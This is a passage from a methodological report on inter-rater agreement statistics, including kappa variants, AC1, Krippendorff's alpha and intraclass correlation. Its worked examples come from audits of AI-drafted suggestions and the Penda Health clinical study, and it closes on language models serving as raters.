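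In Gwet's example, two raters sorted 125 cases into a common category and a rare one. They agreed that 118 cases belonged in the common category. One rater put two cases in the rare category and the other put five there, but they never chose the same case. The table compares this example with the 100 suggestions, treating the rare category as "contains an error".

| Measure | The 100 suggestions | Gwet's 125 cases |
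|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Chance agreement, as kappa defines it | 0.923 | 0.945 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.48 | −0.02 |
| Agreement on errors | 0.50 | 0 |
| AC1 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Gwet considers the low kappa-type figures for the 125 cases unreasonable because the raters agreed on almost everything. That objection is fair if the purpose is to describe how often two raters make the same decision. But if the raters were auditors looking for factual errors, they would have made seven flags without agreeing on any error, and an AC1 of 0.94 would not show this. For an error audit, AC1 adds little to raw agreement and should not be reported without the agreement on errors.

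Gwet also tested the measures by simulation, with 95% of the items in one category. AC1 came within about 2% of the true reliability, while kappa was between 32% and 60% too low. However, the simulated raters behaved as AC1 assumes, either knowing the right answer or guessing at random. An auditor who misses a misquoted answer and passes the draft isn't guessing, and may feel quite sure about it. The simulation shows that AC1 works well if raters behave as Gwet assumes, but it doesn't measure how many real errors of judgement are guesses.

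### Near misses and opposite grades

Plain kappa counts every disagreement equally. *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa* (Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt, 1969) recommends it when all disagreements are equally serious, which is rarely true of ordered grades. If raters grade drafts as "send", "edit" or "reject", a split between "send" and "edit" may be a matter of taste, while a split between "send" and "reject" suggests that one of them missed something.

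Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, allowed for this by giving each kind of disagreement its own penalty:

weighted kappa = 1 − (total observed penalty / total penalty expected by chance)

*Linear* weights make the penalty equal to the number of steps between the two grades, so on a three-point scale it is 1 for neighbouring grades and 2 for opposite ones. *Quadratic* weights square the number of steps, which makes the penalties 1 and 4. If every disagreement has a penalty of 1, the formula gives plain kappa.

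In this invented example, two raters grade 100 drafts. The numbers in brackets are those expected by chance, given how often each rater used each grade.

| | Second rater: send | Second rater: edit | Second rater: reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: send | 44 (25) | 6 (15) | 0 (10) | 50 |
| First rater: edit | 6 (15) | 20 (9) | 4 (6) | 30 |
| First rater: reject | 0 (10) | 4 (6) | 16 (4) | 20 |
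| Total | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |

The raters disagreed on 20 drafts, always by one step, so the observed penalty is 20 with either linear or quadratic weights. Chance would produce 42 disagreements of one step and 20 of two steps. With linear weights, the expected penalty is 42 + 2 × 20 = 82, and weighted kappa is 1 − 20/82, or 0.76. With quadratic weights, the expected penalty is 42 + 4 × 20 = 122, and weighted kappa is 0.84.

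Suppose another pair of raters also agreed on 80 drafts and used each grade as often as the first pair did, but 16 of their 20 disagreements were between "send" and "reject".

| | Raters with near misses | Raters with opposite grades | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same grade | 80 | 80 | 38 |
| One step apart | 20 | 4 | 42 |
| Two steps apart | 0 | 16 | 20 |
| Plain kappa | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0 |
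| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0 |

Raw agreement and plain kappa are the same for both pairs, but weighted kappa differs. Warrens (2013), in *Weighted Kappas for 3 × 3 Tables*, proves that the three kappas can come in only two orders on a three-point scale, and finds that with ordered grades quadratic kappa is almost always the highest and plain kappa the lowest. Warrens found only one published table with the reverse order, in Cohen's 1960 paper. If weighted kappa is lower than plain kappa, as with the second pair here, opposite grades are more common than they should be, and it is worth asking the raters what they thought "reject" meant.

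On a three-point scale, kappa with linear weights is an average, with its own weights, of two plain kappas: one for "send" against everything else, and one for "reject" against everything else. These are 0.76 and 0.75 for the raters with near misses, and 0.60 and 0.50 for the raters with opposite grades. A team that mainly wants to find unacceptable drafts should report the kappa for "reject" separately, since the average could hide poor agreement on which drafts to reject.

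#### Choosing the weights

The choice of weights can change kappa considerably. In an illustrative table of 200 cases from Fleiss and colleagues, which Warrens later analysed, unweighted kappa is 0.43, linear weights give 0.49 and quadratic weights give 0.57. Fleiss and colleagues' own weights, set separately for each pair of categories, give 0.51. The categories were psychotic, neurotic and personality disorder, which have no natural order, so counting steps between them makes little sense. With such categories, researchers have to decide how serious each confusion would be, and they should do so before they see the ratings.

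Severity scales for errors have an order, but the steps between grades differ in kind. If the grades are "no error", "minor error" and "major error", raters split between the first two disagree about whether there is an error at all, while raters split between the last two disagree only about how bad it is. Warrens describes weights for scales like this, with a penalty of 2 between "no error" and "minor error", 1 between "minor error" and "major error", and 3 between "no error" and "major error". These weights seem to suit audits of suggestions better than either of the usual choices, but few readers will recognise them, so a report that uses them should print them.

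Measures that count only exact matches can also be misleading when scales have different lengths. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three communication experts grade supportive replies on several scales. The experts' average F1 score, which requires exact matches, was 63.9 out of 100 on a set of three-point questions and 32.0 on a set of seven-point questions. Quadratic weighted kappa, however, was higher on the seven-point questions (0.60) than on the three-point ones (0.46). With seven grades, experts who largely agree will still often be one point apart. The F1 scores therefore don't show that the experts agreed half as well on the longer scale, though the comparison can't isolate the effect of scale length because the questions and conversations also differed.

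### More than two raters

The right measure depends on how many people rated each suggestion and what kind of judgement they gave.

| Design | Measure |
|---|---|
| Two raters, yes-or-no judgements or unordered categories | Cohen's kappa, with agreement on errors |
| Two raters, ordered grades | Weighted kappa |
| Three or more raters, unordered categories, same number of ratings per item | Fleiss' kappa |
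| Any number of raters, some ratings missing, any type of scale | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Two or more raters, numeric scores | Intraclass correlation (ICC) |

*Fleiss' kappa*, which Joseph Fleiss introduced in 1971, compares every pair of raters on each suggestion. If three raters judge a suggestion and two flag it, one of the three pairs agrees, so agreement on that suggestion is one third. Raw agreement is the average over all suggestions. To estimate chance agreement, the calculation pools all the ratings, finds the share in each category, and adds up the squares of those shares.

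Suppose a third rater joins A and B. Of the 100 suggestions, 2 are flagged by all three raters, 1 by two raters, 4 by only one rater, and 93 by none. All three raters agree on 95 suggestions, and one of the three pairs of raters agrees on each of the other 5, so the average agreement is 0.967. The raters made 12 flags in 300 judgements, which is 4% as before, so chance agreement is again 0.923. Fleiss' kappa is (0.967 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923), or 0.57.

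Because Fleiss' kappa pools the ratings, the three people who judge one suggestion don't have to be the same three who judge the next. This suits studies that draw on a pool of online raters, like the teachers who compared replies for Bridge. However, it doesn't show which rater disagrees with the others. Gwet points out that it extends an older measure, Scott's pi, rather than Cohen's kappa, which accounts for each rater's habits separately. Scott's pi and Cohen's kappa give the same result when two raters flag equally often, but differ slightly if one rater is stricter.

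When the same few people rate everything, it helps to report agreement for each pair as well as for the whole group. On one of Kumar and colleagues' questions, about whether a reply showed an understanding of the other person's feelings, two experts had a weighted kappa of 0.62 with each other, but 0.26 and 0.29 with the third. This suggests that the third expert read the question differently from the other two, whereas a single figure for all three would suggest that the question was vague.

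#### When some ratings are missing

Fleiss' kappa in its original form needs the same number of ratings for every item, and it treats a 4 and a 5 as no closer than a 1 and a 5. *Krippendorff's alpha* has neither restriction. Klaus Krippendorff developed it for content analysis, the systematic coding of texts. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form as

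alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is how much ratings of the same item differ. Expected disagreement is how much any two ratings differ when the ratings for all items are pooled. The researcher chooses how to measure the difference between two ratings. For unordered categories, it is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. For numeric scores, it is the squared distance between them. Ordered grades have a separate measure.

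Here is a small invented example, with five drafts graded from 1 to 5 and several grades missing.

| Draft | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Average squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | – | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 5 | – | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | – | 1 |
| 5 | – | 4 | – | no pair |

Draft 5 is left out because it has only one grade, so there is nothing to compare. The other four drafts have nine grades between them. The observed disagreement is the mean of these drafts' average differences, weighted by each draft's number of grades: (2 × 1 + 3 × 0.67 + 2 × 0 + 2 × 1) / 9 = 0.67. Two grades picked at random from the nine have an average squared difference of 4.89. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.67/4.89, or 0.86.

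If a researcher treats the same grades as unordered categories, the observed disagreement is still 0.67, because every difference within a draft was a single point. The expected disagreement falls to 0.83, and alpha is 0.20. Both calculations are correct, but only the numeric one takes into account that the raters were never more than a point apart. Five drafts are far too few for a real study, but the same gap between the two alphas can appear in large studies.

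Alpha can be calculated when some ratings are missing, but the gaps can still bias it. If raters skip the drafts they find hard to judge, the remaining ratings will be mostly of easy drafts and alpha will be too high. Items with only one rating add no information to alpha. In Agweyu and colleagues' study of AI Consult, only about 147 of the 1,469 visits had a second rating, so any measure of agreement is based on those visits.

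### Numeric scores

For scores on a scale such as 0 to 100, the usual measure of agreement is the *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, which this report used earlier to measure how alike the drafts in one tutoring session are. For raters, the ICC is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items, so an ICC of 0.8 means that the other 20% comes from the raters or from noise. If the items barely differ, the ICC will be low even when the raters' scores are close together.

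There are several forms of ICC, and they can give very different results. Some measure consistency, while others measure absolute agreement. Suppose one evaluator gives five support chats scores of 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50, and another gives the same chats 70, 60, 50, 40 and 30. The order and spacing of the scores are the same, so the ICC for consistency is 1. The ICC for absolute agreement is 0.56 because the second evaluator is always 20 points stricter. With a pass mark of 60, the first evaluator would pass four chats and the second would pass two. An ordinary correlation would also be 1, so it is not a good measure of agreement.

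Consistency is enough if the same raters score every item and the scores are used only for comparison. In Cao and colleagues' study, for instance, a strict clinician lowered the scores of all three drafting systems alike. Absolute agreement is needed when a score has to reach a fixed threshold, or when different raters score different items, as in Agweyu and colleagues' study.

The other choice is whether to measure the reliability of one rater's score or of an average of several raters' scores. The average is more reliable because averaging cancels out some of the raters' quirks. Suppose a set of scores has a variance of 100, of which 60 comes from real differences between chats, 20 from some raters being stricter than others, and 20 from everything else. Averaging over three raters divides each of the last two parts by three. A measure of consistency leaves out the part due to strictness.

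| | One rater | Average of three raters |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute agreement | 60/100 = 0.60 | 60/73.3 = 0.82 |
| Consistency | 60/80 = 0.75 | 60/66.7 = 0.90 |

The same ratings can therefore give an ICC anywhere from 0.60 to 0.90. The single-rater figure is right if one person will score each item in the study, even if three people scored each item in the reliability check. The figure for averages is right only if the study will also average several raters' scores. Statistical software often labels the forms with codes from a 1979 paper by Patrick Shrout and Joseph Fleiss, such as ICC(2,1) for the absolute agreement of single raters and ICC(3,k) for the consistency of an average.

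In T-Tech's audits of its customer support chats, twelve evaluators each scored 100 chats per day, with three evaluators to a chat. Borovkov and colleagues report an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for absolute agreement of about 0.8, but they don't say whether it applies to one evaluator or to the average of three. If it applies to one, the ICC for the average would be about 0.92, and if it applies to the average, the ICC for one evaluator would be only about 0.57. The company uses the scores to check that automation hasn't reduced quality, and how far it can rely on a single chat's score depends on which interpretation is right.

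For two raters, quadratic weighted kappa is almost the same as the single-rater ICC for absolute agreement. If both raters give each grade the same number of times, as in the example with near misses, quadratic weighted kappa equals the ordinary correlation between their grades, which is 0.84 in that example. The choice between ICC and weighted kappa therefore matters less than which form of ICC or which kappa weights are used.

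### What a report has to state

A sentence such as "agreement was good (kappa = 0.76)" is not enough for a reader to interpret the figure. The reader also needs the following:

- **The measure and its variant.** For weighted kappa this means the weights, for alpha the type of difference, and for ICC both consistency or absolute agreement and one rater or an average. A kappa of 0.76 could be a linear figure that would have been 0.84 with quadratic weights. Warrens warns that for this reason the same thresholds for "good" agreement can't apply to every version.
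- **The number of raters and items, and how many items had more than one rating.** The last of these is the sample size for agreement. In a simulation, Cicchetti and Fleiss found that weighted kappa needs at least 20 to 100 cases, depending on the number of points on the scale. Rare errors need many more. In Agweyu and colleagues' study, physicians reported hallucinations in 50 responses, so the random tenth with a second rating would contain only about five.
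- **A confidence interval.** Cohen's original papers gave formulas for the standard errors, but Fleiss and colleagues showed that these were wrong, usually by being too large, and published corrected ones. For the 100 suggestions that A and B judged, the corrected formula gives an interval for kappa of 0.04 to 0.92. Even that is rough, since the raters flagged only six different suggestions between them. If B had also flagged one of the suggestions that only A flagged, kappa would have been 0.65. If B had passed one of the two that both flagged, it would have been 0.26.
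- **The raw table.** Four numbers are enough for two raters and a yes-or-no judgement, and from them a reader can calculate every measure for such data in this section. Nobody can work back from a kappa of 0.48 to the table, because many different tables give the same kappa.
- **Whether the raters had discussed the items.** Suppose A and B talk about the four suggestions they disagreed on and decide that three of them do contain errors. They now both flag five, raw agreement rises to 0.99 and kappa to about 0.90. The final list of errors is probably better for the discussion, but the 0.90 describes what two people can settle by talking. The 0.48 from before the discussion is the better guide to what one of them would find working alone.

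## What an agreement figure says about the findings

The results of Penda Health's 2025 study depend on the judgement of 108 physicians, who often disagreed. Korom and colleagues asked them to review the records of 5,666 visits, some handled by clinicians with AI Consult and some by clinicians without it. The physicians looked for errors in the clinicians' work, not in the tool's text, so their agreement doesn't measure how reliably people can spot a wrong suggestion. But it illustrates how much trained professionals can differ over the same record, and how that affects a study's conclusions.

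OpenAI, which funded the study and makes the model behind AI Consult, selected the panel. The members were staff physicians and senior residents from around the world, 29 of them from Kenya, and most worked in fields such as family or emergency medicine. They did not know which clinicians had the tool, or even that the study involved one. For each visit, they saw a form with the patient's history, test results, diagnosis and management plan. They graded the history-taking, investigations, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5 and ticked any specific faults on a list. A grade of 1 or 2 meant a clinically meaningful error.

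The panel's training was thorough. Three physician investigators agreed on reference examples for every grade, and the panel had a video session, regular office hours and further guidance whenever something was ambiguous. Two physicians then independently rated 1,387 of the visits.

| Category | Grades no more than one point apart | Fleiss' kappa for whether there was an error |
|---|---|---|
| History | 77.8% | 0.260 |
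| Investigations | 66.0% | 0.285 |
| Diagnosis | 69.1% | 0.232 |
| Treatment | 67.1% | 0.223 |

Two people choosing grades from 1 to 5 at random would be within a point of each other 52% of the time, so the percentages are less impressive than they look. The kappas are easier to understand as raw agreement. The study's published results imply that the physicians found a treatment error in roughly 53% of visits, so they would have agreed on about 50% of visits by chance. A kappa of 0.223 means that they agreed on about 61%. In the other 39%, one physician saw a treatment error and the other did not.

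### Where "fair" comes from

Korom and colleagues describe this agreement as fair, a term from a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch published in 1977. The survey *Which value aspects are relevant for the evaluation of medical devices?* gives the cut-offs: agreement is poor below 0, slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80 and almost perfect above that.

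The cut-offs are round numbers, and nothing about the raters' work changes when kappa passes 0.40. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, advise against using them. The agreement needed depends on the purpose, and they suggest that 0.70 might be enough for measuring recreational runners' heart rates but not for medical decisions. People also apply the labels to measures other than kappa, for which Landis and Koch proposed them. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (2013), one pair of raters assessing schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757, so the same ratings were "moderate" by kappa and "substantial" by AC1.

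The labels also don't reflect the uncertainty in the estimate. With 1,387 visits rated twice, a 95% confidence interval for Penda's treatment kappa would run from about 0.17 to 0.27, which includes both "slight" and "fair". The medical-device survey used a stricter method, proposed by Gwet, in which a label applies only if there is 95% confidence that the true figure is in that label's range or higher. By that rule, the physicians' agreement on treatment would be "slight".

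Kumar and colleagues also consider the labels arbitrary, and judge reliability against what experts achieve on the same question. Their three communication experts had a median weighted kappa of 0.58 across 21 questions about supportive replies, with a range of 0.11 to 0.84. Agreement was high on whether a reply gave practical advice (0.77), which a reader can see in the text, and low on whether it communicated an understanding of the other person's feelings (0.29). Suppose a new rater has a kappa of 0.30 with the experts on both questions. Both results count as fair on the 1977 scale, but the rater is doing as well as an expert on the question about feelings and far worse than one on the question about advice.

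This yardstick is better for deciding whether a rater can stand in for an expert than for deciding whether a question is worth asking. Experts may disagree because the question is badly worded, and Kumar and colleagues blame unclear definitions for some of their own low figures. The yardstick also helps little with the Penda panel, because the raters there were the experts. Their kappas are the best available estimate of how well physicians can agree when using that form. More reliable judgements would require changing the form or having more physicians rate each visit.

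### Agreement when errors are rare

A common excuse for a low kappa is that what the raters were looking for was rare. In the previous section's example, two raters agreed on 96 of 100 suggestions and had a kappa of 0.48. If each had flagged half the suggestions, the same raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.92. The raters disagree on four suggestions out of 100 in every row of this table.

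| Flagged by each rater | Flagged by both | Kappa | Agreement on errors | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 18 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.02 | 0 | 0.96 |

This happens because two raters flagging at random disagree less often when they flag few suggestions. If each flagged 50 at random, they would disagree on about 50, so four disagreements is very few. If each flagged two at random, they would disagree on about four, as many as the raters in the last row did.

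Kappa can also fall when the raters are just as accurate but the share of wrong suggestions changes. Suppose two raters each flag 70% of wrong suggestions and pass 98% of error-free ones, and their mistakes are independent. If half the suggestions are wrong, their raw agreement is 77% and kappa is 0.50. If 1% are wrong, raw agreement rises to 96% and kappa falls to 0.18. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* treats this as a paradox and recommends AC1 when more than about 60% of cases have the same outcome.

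The low kappa reflects a real problem for an error audit. When 1% of suggestions are wrong, most of these raters' flags are false, and when one rater flags a suggestion, the other flags it only a fifth of the time. Vanbelle and colleagues explain that kappa measures how well raters can tell items apart in a particular population, which is harder when nearly all the items are alike. Kappas from two studies are therefore comparable only if the studies have similar error rates.

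The rarity of errors doesn't explain the Penda agreement figures. The physicians found treatment errors in about half the visits, and kappa is least affected by how common errors are when the rate is near half.

A much more extreme example comes from *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether language models follow clinical guidelines in conversations that another model had written. Clinicians scored a sample of the conversations, giving each one 0, 0.5 or 1 on several questions.

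| Question about the conversation | Share scoring 1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Does it contain the intended recommendation? | Over 90% | −0.01 |
| Does it lead up to the recommendation in a reasonable way? | Over 90% | 0.29 |
| Is it free of anything clinically unreasonable? | 44.3% | 0.72 |

Two groups of clinicians gave identical scores 97.05% of the time on the first question and 86.6% of the time on the second. Tan and colleagues correctly attribute the low kappas to the imbalance in the scores, but a kappa below zero with 97% agreement also means that the two groups almost never gave the same low score to the same conversation. The scores are good evidence that nearly all the conversations contained the recommendation, though they would be useless for finding the few that did not.

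A kappa of zero can be unrelated to the raters' skill. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms that people describe on social media, kappa was zero for some sets of items because one annotator gave every item the same answer. Chance agreement then equals raw agreement, so kappa is zero whatever the other annotator answers. The paper also reports raw agreement and AC1, and both were high.

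### Does AC1 solve the problem?

Westover, Westover and Westover (2024), in *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model*, defend AC1's assumption that raters in effect guess at random on hard cases and get the rest right. If two experts put most cases in one category because most cases belong there, kappa treats their shared preference for that category as chance. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, which Gwet co-wrote, adds that clinicians might lose confidence in a sound diagnosis if they saw a coefficient much lower than the raters' percentage agreement, which ranged from 88% to 100% across the pairs in that study.

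Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that AC1 moves in the wrong direction. As the two categories become more unequal, high raw agreement becomes easier to reach by chance, so the same raw agreement should count for less. Kappa falls, but AC1 rises, as in the table of 96% agreement. They also give an example that, in terms of an audit, has two raters each flag 10 of 100 suggestions and never flag the same one. That is the lowest agreement possible with those counts, and it gives a kappa of −0.11 and an AC1 of 0.76.

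The guessing model also suits an error audit badly even if its assumptions hold. Two raters who guess by coin toss disagree half the time, so four disagreements imply about eight hard suggestions. On those eight, the raters would on average both flag two, both pass two and disagree on four. The raters in the fourth row of the table also both flagged two suggestions and disagreed on four. If Gwet's model is right, every flag they made could have been a guess, and AC1 would still be 0.96.

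Westover and colleagues accept the model but find that Gwet's formula is biased when agreement is neither very high nor very low. Their replacement sets chance agreement to the observed share of disagreements. Four disagreements in 100 give (0.96 − 0.04) / (1 − 0.04), or 0.96. This removes the bias, but the formula now uses only the number of disagreements, so it gives 0.96 for every row of the table, including the one where the raters never flagged the same suggestion.

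The dispute is partly about what people want to know. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites Vach and Gerke's point that replacing kappa with AC1 changes what is estimated and doesn't repair the original estimate. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had two AI models label chat transcripts. They put more weight on the models' raw agreement of 94% than on their kappa of 0.84, because they wanted to describe broad patterns and not individual transcripts. That is reasonable for their data, in which 63% of the transcripts contained some kind of failure, but it would be risky for rare errors. If one rater flagged 0.5% of suggestions and another flagged 6%, their raw agreement could still be over 94%, even though the second count would be twelve times the first.

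Readers' conclusions also depend on where a paper reports each measure. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, reports AC2, the version of AC1 for ordered grades, in its main text and kappa in an appendix. The paper acknowledges that kappa and the other statistics in the appendix "paint a substantially different picture". On one question, kappa with linear weights was 0.40. The paper argues that AC2 is more faithful because most grades were the same, but a reader who skips the appendix would not learn that there was a choice between measures. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* recognises AC1's advantage with rare conditions, but warns against applying the 1977 labels to AC1 or comparing it with kappa.

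### Rater error in a comparison of two groups

Suppose a study compares the error rates of professionals with and without a tool, and raters are equally accurate in both groups. The earlier formula for the rate that raters observe can be rearranged as

observed = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true

The first term is the same for both groups, so subtracting one rate from the other cancels it. The observed difference is therefore the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). For raters with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.98, the factor is 0.68, and a true difference of 10 percentage points would appear as 6.8 points.

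The Penda study has no reference standard for calculating the factor, but kappa gives a rough estimate. If two raters are equally accurate, their mistakes are independent and about half the items contain errors, kappa is close to the square of the factor. The square root of 0.223 is about 0.47, the value expected if each physician classified 74% of visits correctly. The two groups' treatment error rates differed by about 7 points, and dividing by 0.47 suggests the true difference would be about 15 points. This is a rough illustration rather than a corrected result, because it assumes that every visit had a right answer and that the physicians' mistakes were unrelated, but it shows that random disagreement makes a difference look smaller.

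A low kappa is therefore a weak reason to doubt a reported difference, but a better reason to doubt a finding of no difference, because rater errors make real differences harder to detect. If those errors shrink the measured difference to 0.47 of its true size, detecting it takes about four and a half times as many visits as it would with perfect raters.

#### Errors that depend on the group

The factor no longer applies if raters make different mistakes in the two groups. By the end of the Penda study, the median note was about 600 characters long for clinicians with AI Consult, compared with 490 for the others. The physician raters didn't know which group a note came from, but they could see how detailed it was, and a fuller note might make the same treatment look better justified.

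Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the visits in each group contain a treatment error and that physicians catch 74% of these errors in both groups. They also wrongly flag 26% of the error-free visits with short notes but 16% of those with long ones. The observed error rates would be 50% and 45%, even though the true rate is 50% in both groups. Longer notes could also have the opposite effect, by giving physicians more to criticise. Nobody can tell from kappa which happened, because two physicians who read the same long note may be swayed in the same way. To find out, researchers could test the raters against a reference standard separately in each group, or rewrite a sample of notes to a common length and have physicians grade both versions.

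A simpler cause of false differences between groups is having different raters grade each one. Vanbelle and colleagues use an invented example in which five obstetricians classify the same 20 recordings of babies' heart rates. Four call between six and nine recordings abnormal, and the fifth calls 12 abnormal. Suppose two groups had these same 20 recordings. If an obstetrician who flagged six graded one group and the one who flagged 12 graded the other, the study would report rates of 30% and 60%. Having every rater grade a random mixture from both groups prevents this.

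### Averaging several raters

An average of several ratings is more reliable than a single one, and the earlier arithmetic for the intraclass correlation gives the number of raters a study needs. If one rater's reliability is 0.25, then 25% of the variation comes from the items and 75% from the raters and other noise. Averaging over *k* raters divides the 75 by *k*, so the reliability of the average is 25 / (25 + 75/*k*).

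| Raters per item | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.63 |
| 12 | 0.80 |

Fleiss' kappa is very close to an intraclass correlation, as Vanbelle and colleagues explain, so the Penda figures can be used directly in this formula. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about 10 physicians per visit for investigations and 14 for treatment. Few studies could get that many physicians to rate each visit. The usual remedy, a second opinion, raises reliability only from 0.25 to 0.40.

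Whether this matters depends on what the ratings are for. A clinic that wants to discuss a particular visit with the clinician responsible needs a dependable verdict on that visit. A study that compares two groups needs dependable averages, and rating new visits once improves those more efficiently than rating the same visits again. A second rating reduces only the noise from raters, while a new visit also reduces the effect of chance variation between patients. In Korom and colleagues' design, one physician rated about three quarters of the visits and two physicians rated each of the rest. This suits a comparison of groups but would be a poor way to judge individual clinicians.

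The formula also assumes that the raters' mistakes are independent. If all 12 physicians misunderstand an abbreviation, their average will be very reliable and still wrong.

### Careless raters and professional disagreement

Two physicians may disagree because one skimmed the record, or because they have different views about when a cough needs an X-ray. Kappa is the same either way, but the remedies differ. Better instructions, shorter shifts or replacing a rater can reduce carelessness. If competent professionals hold different views, training them to give the same answer would raise kappa by hiding the disagreement.

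Careless or unsure raters can be distinguished from those with a different standard by showing each rater some of the same items again, after long enough for them to have forgotten the first time. Raters who contradict their own earlier judgements are careless or unsure, while those who repeat them but differ from colleagues have a different standard. The strict obstetrician in Vanbelle and colleagues' example seems to have a different standard. That person's raw agreement with the others was between 45% and 60%, while the other four agreed with each other on 88% of recordings on average. Leaving the strict obstetrician out raises the group's kappa from 0.45 to 0.75, but doesn't establish that the other four were right.

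The pattern of disagreement across questions can also help show why people disagree. If the cause is the difficulty of the task, they should disagree most on the questions that experts also find hard. Kumar and colleagues compared their experts with crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. How well the crowdworkers agreed with the experts on each question was only weakly correlated (0.17) with how well the experts agreed among themselves. This suggests that much of the crowdworkers' disagreement came from inattention or lack of skill rather than from hard questions.

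The Penda panel probably had some of both problems. Its members had trained in different health systems, and they were judging whether care was good enough, a question on which doctors can reasonably differ. Factual errors in suggestions should cause less such disagreement. The chat log records whether a pupil answered "Certain" or "Impossible", so two raters who still disagree after checking it do not differ because of their professional views. A kappa of 0.25 would therefore be more worrying in an audit of factual errors than in a review of clinical decisions.

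### When raters agree and are wrong

High agreement doesn't mean the raters are right. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026) shows how large the gap between agreement and accuracy can be. In the study, four language models searched 15,600 annual company filings for numerical limits set by lenders, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. All four models read the same extracted passages, typically about 12% of a document.

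Gun then changed one rule to include limits found in loan contracts attached to the reports. The share of filings with a limit rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points for every model, but disagreement between any two models changed by no more than 0.3 points. The original rule had made all the models miss the same limits, so the error did not show up as disagreement.

To see what was still missing, Gun had other models read a sample of the filings in full. They found a limit in 16 of 220 filings that all four original models had passed, or about 5% after adjusting for how Gun drew the sample. All 16 misses were due to something the original models shared, such as the choice of passages or the wording of the instructions, and not to the models overlooking a limit in the passages they were given. The full readings also came from models, so they may contain mistakes too.

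Human auditors can share a blind spot in the same way. If two of them saw LearnLM's drafts without the conversations, both would pass the message telling a pupil they had answered "Certain", and they would agree perfectly. Two clinicians who checked doses against the same outdated reference sheet would agree just as well. It helps to check what information all the raters had or lacked before relying on a high kappa.

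### Settling disagreements

When raters disagree, researchers still have to decide what to count. They can accept the majority's rating, report the disagreement without resolving it, or have an adjudicator, usually a senior expert, decide the disputed items.

For rare factual errors, adjudication is much better than voting. Suppose three raters with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.98 check 10,000 drafts, 147 of which contain an error. For the table, we assume that the raters' mistakes are independent and that the adjudicator is always right.

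| Rule | Real errors found | False flags left | Drafts the adjudicator reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater alone | 103 | 197 | 0 |
| Majority of three | 115 | 12 | 0 |
| Adjudicator decides when the three disagree | 143 | 0 | About 670 |

The majority vote removes nearly all the false flags but finds only 12 more errors than a single rater would. When one rater notices a misquoted answer and two do not, the majority is wrong. Factual claims can be checked, so it makes more sense to look into a lone flag than to outvote it. Many teams have the raters discuss their differences until they agree, as the annotators for *Move Fast and Mend Things* did to create a reference standard. This saves bringing in a third person, but the more senior or more confident rater may win the argument without being right.

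An adjudicator still doesn't see the errors that every rater missed. There are only four in this example, but there would be many more if the raters tended to miss the same errors, as Gun's models did. The adjudicator should also read a random sample of the drafts that everyone passed, using more information than the raters had.

For questions of professional judgement, there may be no fact for an adjudicator to find, in which case the adjudicator's answer is one more opinion. A majority vote at least reflects what most of the panel thought, but it gives the same verdict for a 7–5 split as for a 12–0 vote. Reporting the spread of votes preserves that difference. When two physicians had rated a visit, Korom and colleagues gave each rating half the weight, so a visit on which they disagreed counted as half an error. This treats both opinions equally and works well for comparing groups.

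It also makes the overall error rate look more settled than it was. The averaged rate was 53% of visits. Based on the approximate figures above, the same ratings would have given a rate of about 34% if the study had counted only visits where both physicians saw a treatment error, and about 72% if it had counted every visit where at least one did.

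## Language models as raters

The 108 physicians in the Penda study rated 5,666 of its nearly 40,000 visits. To cover the rest, Korom and colleagues gave the physicians' form and instructions to two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3. Models are attractive as raters mainly because they are fast. *Artificial Authority*, a review of model raters in healthcare, describes a model that graded a summary of a patient's records in 22 seconds, compared with about 10 minutes for a physician. At those speeds, 10,000 summaries would take physicians nearly 1,700 hours and the model about 61, or much less if several copies ran at once. With a model, a team can also repeat the whole check every time it changes the drafting tool's prompt, which few teams could do with physicians.

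### How a model checks a suggestion

The instructions for a language model rater are much like those for a human rater. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025), researchers told o3 to act as an experienced medical professional and gave it the task, the patient's text and the correct answer. For each output, o3 had to give a yes-or-no verdict on hallucination, omission and incompleteness, with a short reason based on the evidence. A live suggestion has no correct answer to compare it with, so the rater has to check it against the conversation or the record.

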